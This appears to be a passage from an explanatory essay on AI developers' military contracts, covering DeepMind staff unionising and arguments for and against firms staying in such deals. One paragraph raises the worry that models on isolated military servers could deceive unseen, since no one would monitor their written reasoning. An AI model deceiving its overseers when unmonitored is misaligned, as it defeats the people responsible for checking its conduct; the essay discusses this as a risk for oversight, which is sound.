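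Some DeepMind employees in London are trying to unionise. Computer Weekly reported that 98% supported seeking recognition in a vote of Communication Workers Union members at the laboratory, though other staff did not take part. The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

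On 12 November, the union and its partner, Unite, asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a union official complained that management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not.

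Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that, by 1 December, organisers expected about 1,200 employees to vote soon. The organisers hope to win a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Compulsory union recognition in Britain generally covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so even a successful ballot might not oblige Google to negotiate about its customers.

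The clearest change so far is in former employees' freedom to criticise Google. Google employees sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and Liguori broke hers to explain why she had left. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce this agreement against former employees who criticise the company. Google also left a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm programme, according to Tom's Hardware. Turner attributes this to an internal ethics review, so the company can still refuse a particular weapons project. But there is no sign that staff pressure has changed the classified agreement.

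### The case for staying

A developer that stays may learn things that an outsider can't. The 2025 contracts provide for the Pentagon and all four companies to share information with each other, and OpenAI now has engineers working beside military users. But a contract alone does not guarantee this knowledge. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's staff might be able to answer such a question and press for changes within the government, though probably not in public.

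Developers that stay might also prevent mistakes. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should say openly that they will work with the four companies to understand how the companies test their models. A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and a military that wants accurate targeting has reason to listen. This influence may be easier to get than a restriction because it doesn't require the military to give up any use.

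Turner's concern about unsupervised models supports this argument too. He expects Google's models to run on isolated military servers, where nobody trained to look for deception would read the models' written reasoning. Safety researchers with security clearances could do this if they had access to the records.

The supplier's replacement might also be less careful. xAI had already accepted all lawful uses when OpenAI signed, and Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and still had xAI's models. Suppose officers make 1,000 requests a year that a model should refuse. If OpenAI's filters stop 30% of them and a rival's stop 10%, OpenAI prevents 200 harmful uses by staying. But a more capable model may encourage more use. If officers make 1,300 such requests with OpenAI's model, 910 get through, slightly more than the 900 that would have with the rival's. The benefit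 of staying therefore depends on how much the developer adds to the military's total use of AI, as well as on what share of harmful requests its filters stop.

### How staying could weaken a developer

Military revenue might gradually make a developer less willing to refuse, but the known contracts are too small to do this at the largest companies. An agreement worth at most $100 million a year would equal about 0.03% of the $350 billion in revenue Alphabet reported for 2024. Dependence on the government as a whole is a more serious concern. Turner warned colleagues that Google would give in, pointing to its many other government contracts and its antitrust disputes with the government. A developer may worry that refusing one military use would hurt it in all of these dealings.

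Staying can also change who works at the company. Employees who object most strongly are the most likely to leave, so the next proposal meets less resistance. Similarly, investors who sell their shares leave the votes to people who care less. Senior staff who remain after the company crosses a line they had promised to defend may lose credibility. Turner argues that officials will then take their next threat to resign less seriously. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Some people may stay because they think they can prevent something worse.

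The agreements also set a precedent. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan feared that terms written for today's models would be hard to tighten once they become more capable. Each company that signs also gives the Pentagon another substitute for those that refuse. OpenAI opposed punishing Anthropic, but its own agreement made Anthropic easier to replace. Officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.

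Close involvement can also strengthen a supplier's position, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude. Anthropic had worked with defence agencies since 2024 and still refused to drop its restrictions, so staying doesn't inevitably make a developer compliant. But the Pentagon had already accepted those restrictions. If the reported terms are right, Google agreed to supply its models without any binding restriction and would have to ask for its first.
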